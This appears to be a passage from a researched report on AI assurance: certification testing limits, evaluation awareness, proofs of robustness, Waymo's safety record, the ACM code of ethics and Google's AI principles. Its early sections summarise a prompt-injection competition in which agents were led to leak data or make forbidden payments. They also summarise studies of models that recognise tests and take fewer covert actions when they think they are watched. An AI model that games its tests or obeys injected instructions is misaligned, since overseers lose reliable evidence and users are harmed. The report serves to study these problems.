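Test counts are public for three certificate holders. KPMG reports more than 900 tests, Harvey reports more than 3,000, and Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* gives 5,835 for ElevenLabs. The table shows the highest failure rate the rule of three would allow for each if no test had found a failure.

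| Company | Tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 900 | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| Harvey | 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| ElevenLabs | 5,835 | 0.05% | 510 |

These figures show how little a few thousand tests can establish about a product with millions of uses. They are not estimates of how often the three products fail, because many of the tests were attacks, which should be harder than ordinary requests, and the companies do not claim that their products passed every test.

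Testing sets a much weaker upper limit on the rate of any single kind of failure. Harvey says AIUC lists 86 categories of risk. If testers divided 3,000 tests evenly among them, each category would get about 35. An agent could pass all 35 and still have a failure rate of about 8% in that category.

### Why the real failure rate can be higher

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the agent will face. Suppose the testers of the refund agent type all their requests, but one real customer in 100 sends a photograph of a receipt, and the agent mishandles a tenth of the photographs. The photographs alone would cause 1,000 failures in a million uses, a rate of 0.1%, and no number of typed tests would reveal them.

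Customers also change the product. Moras, in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, says that evaluators tested Cursor's coding agents in "a representative enterprise configuration". Cursor's customers can write their own rules for the agents and add checks on what the agents do. A customer with looser settings may be using a version that the evaluators never tested. AIUC advises banks that a supplier's certificate does not show whether a bank's own set-up is properly controlled.

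Attackers are a bigger problem for the formula because they look for the worst case rather than the average. Suppose one attack in 10,000 gets an unauthorised refund. A run of 3,000 random tests has only a 26% chance of finding one, while a criminal whose software makes 50,000 attempts has a better than 99% chance and can then reuse the successful attack. AIUC-1 requires safeguards against automated probing, such as limits on how many queries each user can make, which should slow such a search.

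*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition held that year, in which people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. The participants submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3%, made an agent break its rules, for example by giving away data or making a forbidden payment. When the researchers turned the best attacks into a test set, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Those agents are now old, and newer ones may resist the same attacks better, but a bank still cannot learn much from a low average success rate about the attack that someone will eventually find.

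The formula also assumes that the agent stays the same. AIUC advises banks to reassess whatever is affected by changes such as a new model version, new instructions, new tools or wider permissions. Certified companies must decide which changes need internal approval, and the standard suggests including any that shifts test performance by 10%. However, the next outside test could be three months away. If testers could combine four quarterly runs of 3,000 clean tests each, the limit would fall to 0.025%. But AIUC repeats the tests because agents change, and testers can combine the runs only if nothing important changed during the year.

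### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Its engineers designed it to do this. Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often look different from real ones. This is called evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both models and people did better with transcripts of agents than with ordinary chats, which is a problem for anyone certifying agents.

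*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that recognising a test changes what a model does. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that believing this made covert actions less likely. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

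Developers now report evaluation awareness when they release models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations in an automated audit. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which look for behaviour the developers did not intend. But the system card, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reported that the new model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Similar scores are harder to interpret if one model recognises more of the tests.

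These measurements may also be too low, because researchers often count a model as aware only if it mentions the test, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. AIUC similarly tells banks not to treat a model's written reasoning as a reliable record of how it reached a decision.

Evaluation awareness, an agent's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make a clean result almost uninformative. Suppose an agent passes all 3,000 tests but recognises 80% of them, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 600 tests provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the highest plausible failure rate is 0.5% instead of 0.1%. If the agent recognises every test, even a million clean results provide no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

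According to Limebear, AIUC tests agents in the customer's production system, so the environment is real. But a blatant request for an illegal refund may still look like a test to the agent, and none of AIUC-1's 51 requirements mentions this problem.

### What a mathematical proof can add

Testers can try only some of the possible attacks, but a proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has thought of. The best-known way to get such a proof for image classifiers is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

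The method adds random noise to an image thousands of times, asks the classifier to label each noisy copy and takes the most common label. If someone alters the original image slightly, its noisy copies will still look much like the old ones, so the vote can shift only by a limited amount. No change smaller than the following radius can alter the winning label:

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB is the probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28.

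If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and 10% "speed limit", the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who spread a change of 0.64 evenly over a typical 224-by-224-pixel image could alter each value by less than half of one of the 256 usual brightness levels. Nobody would see the difference, and the label would provably stay the same.

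But turning even one pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, which is too large. A sticker on the stop sign, fog or a different camera angle would be far outside the guarantee. The proof also doesn't show that the label was right. If the classifier had mistaken a billboard for a stop sign in 90% of the copies, the proof would guarantee the wrong label within the same radius. Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct label for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, against any change smaller than 0.5.

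The proof still involves some statistics, because nobody knows pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. Their trials were independent, however, because they generated the noise themselves. People testing an AI agent can't generate its future customers that way.

Language is harder because a tiny edit, such as adding "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Kumar and colleagues therefore proved a narrower guarantee in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). Attackers sometimes add a string of nonsense to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The researchers' method deletes the end of the prompt piece by piece and runs the filter on each shortened version. If the filter would catch the request alone, the method will also catch it with any added ending up to a set length,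 because one of the shortened versions is the request alone. The guarantee does not cover reworded requests, and checking so many versions takes time.

Certification schemes for AI products make little use of such proofs. AIUC-1 requires none. HITRUST, whose security certificates are common in American healthcare, requires companies to consider whether their models need extra protection, such as randomised smoothing, and to add it if they decide that they do. One obstacle for language models is that nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer, so it is unclear what a proof should show.

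Proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around a model. Engineers could prove that a payment program never releases more than $100 without a person's approval, whatever the agent requests. Such a proof would hold even if the agent recognised tests or was manipulated by a prompt injection, but it would not stop the agent from sending $100 to the wrong customer.

### Evidence from 270 million miles

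A long record of real use can reveal failures too rare to show up in tests. Waymo, whose driverless taxis operate in several American cities, has one of the best records of any AI product. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

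This evidence avoids two of the problems with tests, because the streets and the other drivers were real and there was no test for the software to detect. Its weaknesses are that Waymo did the analysis, the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, and the miles come from many successive versions of the software.

Even 270 million miles provides little evidence about the rarest and worst outcomes. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is another application of the rule of three. Waymo has only now covered roughly that distance, so its record is much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths.

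On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered a section closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

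Waymo's excellent average did not reveal the freeway problem. Construction closures make up a small share of all driving, so a car could handle them badly and still have a very good overall record. Since Waymo says the incidents involved no injuries or collisions, they would not have changed its injury-crash rate. The failures were probably not independent either. We can infer little about the next driver from one human driver's mistake at a road closure, but Waymo's cars share software, so if one handles a situation badly, many others may too.

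AI agents have no public record comparable to Waymo's. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage banks to classify AI incidents in a common way and to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. By that definition, the cars in the construction zone were a near miss. Insurance claims would be a poor substitute, because nobody makes a claim when nothing has been damaged.

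## The ACM Code of Ethics and professional bodies

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society with more than 100,000 members worldwide, all of whom agree to follow its code of ethics. The certificates described so far apply to companies or their products, while a professional code applies to individuals and is supposed to cover them in every job they take. Medicine also has professional codes, but doctors need a licence to practise, whereas programmers can work without a licence or ACM membership.

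### What members promise

ACM introduced its first code in 1966. The current version (ACM, 2018), which replaced the 1992 code, has 25 principles. Most are general, such as avoiding harm, being honest and respecting privacy. Members must report signs of risks that could cause harm, and may need to "blow the whistle" if their managers do nothing. When principles conflict, the public good is "the paramount consideration".

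Principle 2.5 requires "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, as with most large language models, its makers must reassess them frequently or not deploy it. The code doesn't say how often, so one engineer on the medicines chatbot discussed earlier might reassess the risks after each of its 400 yearly changes, another might do so every quarter, and both could claim to follow the code. ACM acknowledges that the code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

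A task force of 26 people wrote the text. ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM, published the first draft in December 2016. Two more drafts followed, and members could discuss the last one online and answer a survey about individual principles. ACM's Council adopted the final version on 22 June 2018. The process was more open than the one for the European AI standards because ACM named everyone on the task force and anyone can read the code for free.

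### Complaints and sanctions

In 2022, ACM normally required complaints to arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ethics committee decided whether to pursue them. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to a ban on publishing or expulsion. A member who contested a penalty could ask for a hearing, usually before the Council, where three-quarters of all Council members had to agree on any sanction. ACM has since revised its enforcement policy, and a committee now decides appeals instead of the president.

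The procedure allowed ACM to decline any complaint, including one already the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation. This is understandable for a society that relies on volunteers, but the worst cases of harmful software are the most likely to end up in court.

ACM's ethics committee receives 5 to 10 complaints a year under the code, and 2 to 5 of them are suitable for investigation, according to Communications of the ACM (2023). However, a table in the same article gives the number of investigations as 5 to 10. There may be few complaints because misconduct is rare, or because people don't think of complaining to ACM. Somebody harmed by a program seldom knows who wrote it or whether that person belongs to a professional society.

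ACM does not appear to publish the number of people it has sanctioned under the code. Its *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* for 2023–24 mentions "dozens of meetings" about complaints but gives no totals. In 2023 a committee proposed a disclosure policy that would have included publishing yearly figures and letting conference leaders know who had committed serious violations. A law firm warned that the policy carried a significant risk of defamation claims. But yearly totals would not identify anyone, and other societies publish them. The American Physical Society reported 33 complaints in 2025, up from 17, in its *2025 Ethics Report*.

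ACM does publish figures on complaints under a separate set of rules for its journals and conferences. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* reports 376 complaints in the fiscal years 2017 to 2025. ACM has upheld 115, rejected 68 after investigation and dismissed 95 without one. The rest are unresolved. Most complaints in fiscal 2025 concerned authorship, including plagiarism. In one case, ACM barred a professor for a year after students used generative AI to make up a paper's reference list and nobody checked it.

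The best-documented sanction under the code itself also concerned academic publishing. In June 2021 the Council voted unanimously to expel Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida, and banned Li from publishing with ACM until 2036. According to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM, investigators found that Li had given a student the names and scores of the reviewers of their joint paper, and had the student draft reviews for those reviewers to post. Li also pressed the student to publish after the student warned that the results might be wrong or falsified.

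ACM can enforce its rules in such cases because it runs the conferences. It keeps a database of sanctioned people, which organisers queried nearly 400,000 times in roughly its first year, and no banned person turned up in a forbidden role. A long publication ban can badly damage an academic career, but an engineer at an AI company could lose ACM membership and keep their job.

### Does reading the code change decisions?

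Even a rarely enforced code could be useful if it helped people make better decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. They asked participants to imagine being the new lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and received a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

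Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". The researchers had adapted most of them from questions programmers had posted online about subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. One scenario resembled Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and another involved taking a company's data home on a personal hard drive.

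The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any scenario, among students or professionals. In the Volkswagen scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not (38%).

These groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. For the Volkswagen scenario, the 95% confidence interval for the change in willingness to cheat runs from a 13-point reduction to a 24-point increase. A code that stopped one developer in ten from writing such software would be well worth having, and this experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

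The design may also have hidden an effect, because the comparison group had been told about the company's strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one. Participants saw the code once, for a few minutes, and risked nothing by their answers. At a real company, they could lose their jobs for refusing an order, but they might also have colleagues who knew the code and would support them. Only 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that ACM had a code, so the result is weak evidence about people who have studied it for years.

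Knowledge of a real scandal may have mattered more. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, teaching engineers about past disasters is easy enough to be worth testing properly.

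Studies in other fields have had mixed results on whether codes of ethics reduce unethical decisions. McNamara and colleagues cite six that found fewer such decisions when a code was present and two that found no significant effect. Research on moral reminders is also mixed. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that students cheated less on a paid test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. When Verschuere and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 19 laboratories with more than 4,600 participants, the reminder did not reduce cheating.

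Explicit promises have done better. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) had more than 21,000 people play an online game in which they could make money by evading a tax. Ten of the 21 honesty oaths tested raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The wording made a large difference, and experts could not predict which oaths would work best. An engineer who signs a statement before each release, such as "I have reported every failed safety test I know of", is doing something closer to taking one of these oaths than to accepting 25 principles on joining ACM. But the tax game doesn't show whether such a statement would work in a company rushing to release a product.

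Research on university honour codes suggests that colleagues' behaviour matters too. McCabe and Treviño (1993) surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges and found less self-reported cheating where there was an honour code. But students' beliefs about how their classmates behaved predicted cheating more strongly than the presence of a code did.

### Why medical ethics may not transfer

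Many AI codes resemble the principles of medical ethics, which include doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices and treating people justly. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that those principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a legal and professional duty to put patients' interests first. AI developers owe their main duty to their employer, whose interests may conflict with those of the people its systems affect, such as applicants assessed by a bank's loan software.

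Doctors have also had centuries to work out what good practice means, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules followed the Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared professional tradition of this kind.

The other two are tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and detailed guidance on difficult cases, and a system for holding people to account, such as medical licensing. In AI, it can be hard even to decide which member of a large team is responsible for a harmful result.

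Mittelstadt's point about history may be the easiest to answer, since medicine also began without a history to draw on, and AI now has scandals of its own to learn from. Legal accountability has also increased since 2019. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that sell high-risk AI, although most of those duties do not yet apply and none falls on engineers personally. But medicine and AI development still differ in their aims. Mittelstadt concedes that a hospital may also be short of money, but strict regulation limits what it can do to patients to save money.

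### Agreement in words

*The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents from companies, governments, professional bodies and others. No principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half. The table adds invented examples of how two organisations could accept the same principle and do opposite or very different things.

| Principle | Guidelines mentioning it | One organisation might | Another might |
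|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Tell a rejected applicant the reasons | Publish the model's code |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Make the same share of mistakes in each group | Select the same share of each group |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Keep a powerful model private to prevent misuse | Release it so that outsiders can find its flaws |
| Responsibility | 60 | Name a manager who answers for the system | Promise to compensate victims |
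| Privacy | 47 | Delete users' conversations | Keep them securely to investigate abuse |

A code that requires "fair" AI does not specify which of the three measures the bank in the earlier loan example should choose. Mittelstadt argues that such words conceal political disagreements that people discover only when they try to build something. Vague wording leaves room to adapt a principle to local conditions, but it also lets a company choose whichever meaning costs it least.

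Later surveys found many more documents but much the same vocabulary, so the extra documents would not help the bank much. A 2021 article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* cites a catalogue of more than 150 AI ethics guidelines and a broader study of 634 "soft law" programmes, meaning rules or commitments that no court enforces. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) reviewed 200 guidelines and again found that transparency was the most common principle, followed by reliability and fairness.

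### The IEEE's attempt at a procedure

The IEEE, a professional association for engineers, has tried to supply the practical methods that Mittelstadt found missing. Its standard IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes how to take ethical concerns into account when designing a system, but does not specify which values should take priority.

Suppose a company is designing a camera that detects when residents of a care home fall. Under IEEE 7000, the company would first describe how the home will use the camera and identify everyone affected, including visitors and night staff. It would ask them about benefits and harms, and consider what duties it owes them and how the product might affect people's character. Residents might care most about privacy in the bathroom, and their children about a quick response to a fall. The company's managers would rank these values and commit to the ranking.

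Engineers would then turn each value into requirements they can test. "Respect privacy" might become "the camera sends an outline of the body, never a picture". They would look for ways the design could fail to meet each requirement, and keep records that let others trace the requirement back to the original concern. An auditor could check that no picture leaves the camera, which is much easier than checking whether a company respects privacy. But another company could follow the same steps, rank safety above privacy and have its camera send pictures.

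The IEEE's CertifAIEd certification programme assesses AI products against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The IEEE trains and authorises the assessors. The result applies to a particular product, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Public evidence of CertifAIEd's use consists mainly of case studies, including one the IEEE published about the City of Vienna, an early user. These can show that an organisation completed the assessment. To find out whether residents were better off, researchers would have to compare certified systems with similar uncertified ones.

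### Licensing the people who build AI

Licensing could provide the accountability that professional codes lack. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that without licensed practitioners, a profession has nobody to impose its rules on. A licence would also strengthen an engineer's position against a manager. Engineers at Volkswagen objected to the cheating software internally but did not go to the authorities. If the law had required a licensed engineer to approve the software, the company would have had to find one willing to risk their career by signing.

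ACM opposed licensing software engineers around 2000, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. A US national body for engineering licences nonetheless introduced a software exam in 2013, then dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Demand was low partly because most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products from licensing. An AI licence with the same exemption would exclude almost everyone who trains large models.

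An exam for AI engineers would also have to test knowledge that changes every few months. Nobody can yet calculate how a language model will behave in the way a licensed engineer can calculate whether a bridge design will hold. A signature on a model's release could therefore show that somebody had accepted responsibility and done the agreed tests, but not that the model was safe. Requiring a signature might still be useful if the signer could refuse to sign without being immediately replaced.

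Recent proposals are more modest. BCS, the British professional body for computing, argued in 2024 that people in high-stakes AI jobs should be registered professionals who meet independent standards. In 2025 ISACA, an association for IT auditors, launched an AI auditing certificate for people who already hold an audit qualification. The UK government's 2025 plan to certify people who evaluate AI begins with a voluntary code of ethics. These schemes may help employers find competent people, but an engineer can build AI without joining any of them.

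ACM is also trying to reach people outside its membership. The International Federation for Information Processing, whose members are national computing societies, has adopted the ACM code, and in 2024 BCS was considering it. The ethics committee's 2023–24 report lists a $5,000 project on applying the code to non-members.

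## Google's AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a military contract. The company promised, among other things, not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its AI models for classified work. The ACM code applies to its members wherever they work, whereas Google's principles apply only to Google, which wrote them, interprets them and can change them.

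### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Fortune (2026) describes that analysis as part of the military's targeting work. In an April letter, reprinted by IT-Online (2018), Google staff asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". About 4,000 people signed, and some employees resigned in May, as Gray (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. Google let the contract expire, and the software company Palantir took over the work.

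On 7 June, Google announced seven objectives for its AI, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. It also listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where the risk was material, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it)
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
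- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies intended for uses that would break generally recognised rules of international law or human rights

Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. Kelleher (2018) was more skeptical in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google's staff had asked for a ban on warfare technology, but Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

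The word "principal" was also open to interpretation. A program that finds vehicles in drone footage could help a rescue team look for people stranded by a flood, or help an air force choose a truck to bomb. Google could argue that the program's principal purpose is to label objects, while a protester could answer that the air force's "implementation" of it facilitates injury. The code therefore might not have prohibited Project Maven, the contract that led Google to write it.

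### How the reviews worked

By December 2018, Google had set up three groups to apply the principles. A "responsible innovation" team, which included ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across the company advised, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. Google later added committees for particular businesses. In its cloud division, four senior executives had to agree unanimously on any early deal for custom AI or refer it to a higher level.

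Any team could ask for a review, and reviewers also regularly looked at new products and research papers. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* compares the method to case law. Reviewers identified the relevant principles, weighed the possible benefits and harms, consulted specialists and applied precedents. They could approve a project, reject it or ask for changes.

Google says it carried out more than 100 reviews in the first six months. Most projects went ahead, but the company has described several that did not, or that changed:

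| Project | What Google decided |
|---|---|
| General-purpose face recognition for cloud customers | Held back in 2018. Google later sold a restricted tool that recognises celebrities. |
| Software that imitates a voice from a small amount of data | Published the research paper in 2019 but withheld the code and the models, because of the risk of misuse |
| AI that judges whether people are creditworthy | Rejected as a cloud product in 2019 and again in 2020. Google then paused custom versions too. |
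| Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions | Kept from the public in 2022, partly because it reproduced stereotypes about sex and skin colour |

The credit decision is the most impressive because banks would have paid for such a product. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), a committee concluded that a system built with the technology and data of the time could disadvantage people by race or sex. Another committee then turned down many individual deals, which led to the general pause. Decisions on individual cases can in this way turn a vague principle ("avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias") into a usable rule.

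Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes how reviewers changed its image generator Imagen as well as delaying it. At first they stopped even Google's own staff from generating pictures of people. Staff complained that rival products allowed it, so researchers generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could detect the realistic ones. Google then allowed pictures of people as long as the faces were not photorealistic.

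All of this evidence comes from Google, which also chose the examples. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reports hundreds of reviews but describes three. An outsider cannot tell whether those three were typical, or whether a committee also approved alarming projects. Google did sometimes bring in outsiders. For example, the non-profit BSR published a summary of its human rights assessment of the celebrity tool.

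### The outside council and Timnit Gebru

In December 2018 Google promised an outside advisory group. It announced the eight members in March 2019 and disbanded the group just over a week later. Biometric Update's *Google cancels AI ethics council plans following controversy* reports that more than 2,300 employees signed a petition after Google appointed Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whom critics accused of hateful statements. Staff pressure, which had helped to create the code, also helped to end the only standing group of outsiders meant to advise on it. Google could have replaced James or chosen a new council, but its executives kept the final say.

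Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had not met the company's standard for publication.

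In the sixth principle, Google committed to "open inquiry", but Gebru had no independent body to appeal to under it. The managers judging her paper worked for a company that was developing the technology she criticised. Google's 2021 report mentions only that "a prominent researcher" had left, and says the company then made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent. It also says the executive council had considered large language models and decided that Google should launch none without a full review.

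### Selling general-purpose tools

While the ban on weapons was still in force, Google took on large government cloud contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers under Project Nimbus. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion.

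These contracts did not necessarily break the code. Under the seventh principle, reviewers were to consider whether Google was providing a general-purpose tool or building something custom. For instance, a missile manufacturer might rent Google's image-recognition software to inspect welds, and Google could say that it had designed software for inspecting welds. As AI became more general, a ban on designing weapons restricted less of what Google could sell to people who make or use them.

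### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and the list of prohibited applications with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. *Responsible AI*, the blog post announcing the change, began with the company's annual report and an update to its safety framework for advanced models, and did not mention that Google had removed the list.

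Google gave several reasons for revising its principles. AI had grown from "a niche research topic" into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and governments and bodies such as ISO had published their own frameworks. Google also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", in which it believed democracies should lead. It wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to create AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

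Only the last of these reasons explains why Google needed to remove the ban on weapons. The popularity of AI might justify rewriting a code, but billions of people can use a chatbot whether or not its maker refuses to build weapons. The new frameworks do not replace the ban either, because neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework, on which Google now bases its annual report, specifies which customers a company should refuse.

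| Subject | 2018 principles | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy AI whose principal purpose is to injure people | No specific rule |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific rule |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Google's work will "stay consistent with" them |
| Risk of harm | Benefits must substantially outweigh it | The same test |

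The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said their core had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh harm. The last row of the table supports him on that test. But the rule on weapons applied regardless of benefits, so a reviewer could have used it to reject a weapon that Google's managers considered highly beneficial.

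OpenAI had made a similar change a year earlier. Until January 2024, its usage policy for customers prohibited "military and warfare" uses by name. OpenAI removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as cybersecurity with a Pentagon research agency, fitted its mission. In its published note on the update, OpenAI mentioned greater clarity but not the military, and journalists found the change by comparing versions. Google had announced that it was revising its principles, although OpenAI kept more of its original restriction. Both companies had nevertheless moved towards the same kind of contract by early 2026.

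### Classified work and a drone contest

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched an AI service for its staff that ran on Google's Gemini model. In March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the Pentagon's three million personnel, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal and walked away*. This work was unclassified. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google amended its contract on 27 April to cover classified work as well.

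The Pentagon may now use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful military decisions, and must help to adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Google cannot normally see how its models are used there, and would probably never know if an officer used Gemini to rank targets.

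Google told reporters it was "proud" to support national security as one of several AI suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It also had reason to fear refusing the Pentagon. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and blacklisted it after the company declined to remove its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

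It is unclear whether the 2018 list would have prevented the deal. Google could have argued that Gemini's principal purpose is to answer questions and write text. But the old rule also covered "implementation", so a reviewer could have insisted on knowing how the Pentagon would use the model. A contract that allows any lawful purpose makes that impossible to know in advance. The test that survived has the same problem, because nobody can weigh the benefits and harms of an unknown use.

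After the revision, an internal ethics review apparently helped to stop a Google weapons project even though the company no longer had a written ban on weapons. Google had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, but it withdrew on 11 February 2026, officially because of a lack of "resourcing". *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that, according to records seen by Bloomberg, the withdrawal followed the ethics review. The public learned about the review only because someone showed those records to a reporter.

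### Staff as enforcers

On the day Google signed the classified deal, more than 560 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse such work. Soon more than 580 had signed, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents. A third asked to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation. The signers argued that Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses only by rejecting all classified work.

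Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who resigned in June, gives the most detailed account of the internal campaign in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He did not expect Google to care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but thought that a few researchers who were hard to replace might change Pichai's mind. He focused on Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean backed Anthropic in a court filing. Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave over the deal, but Google might have signed the same contract even if he had.

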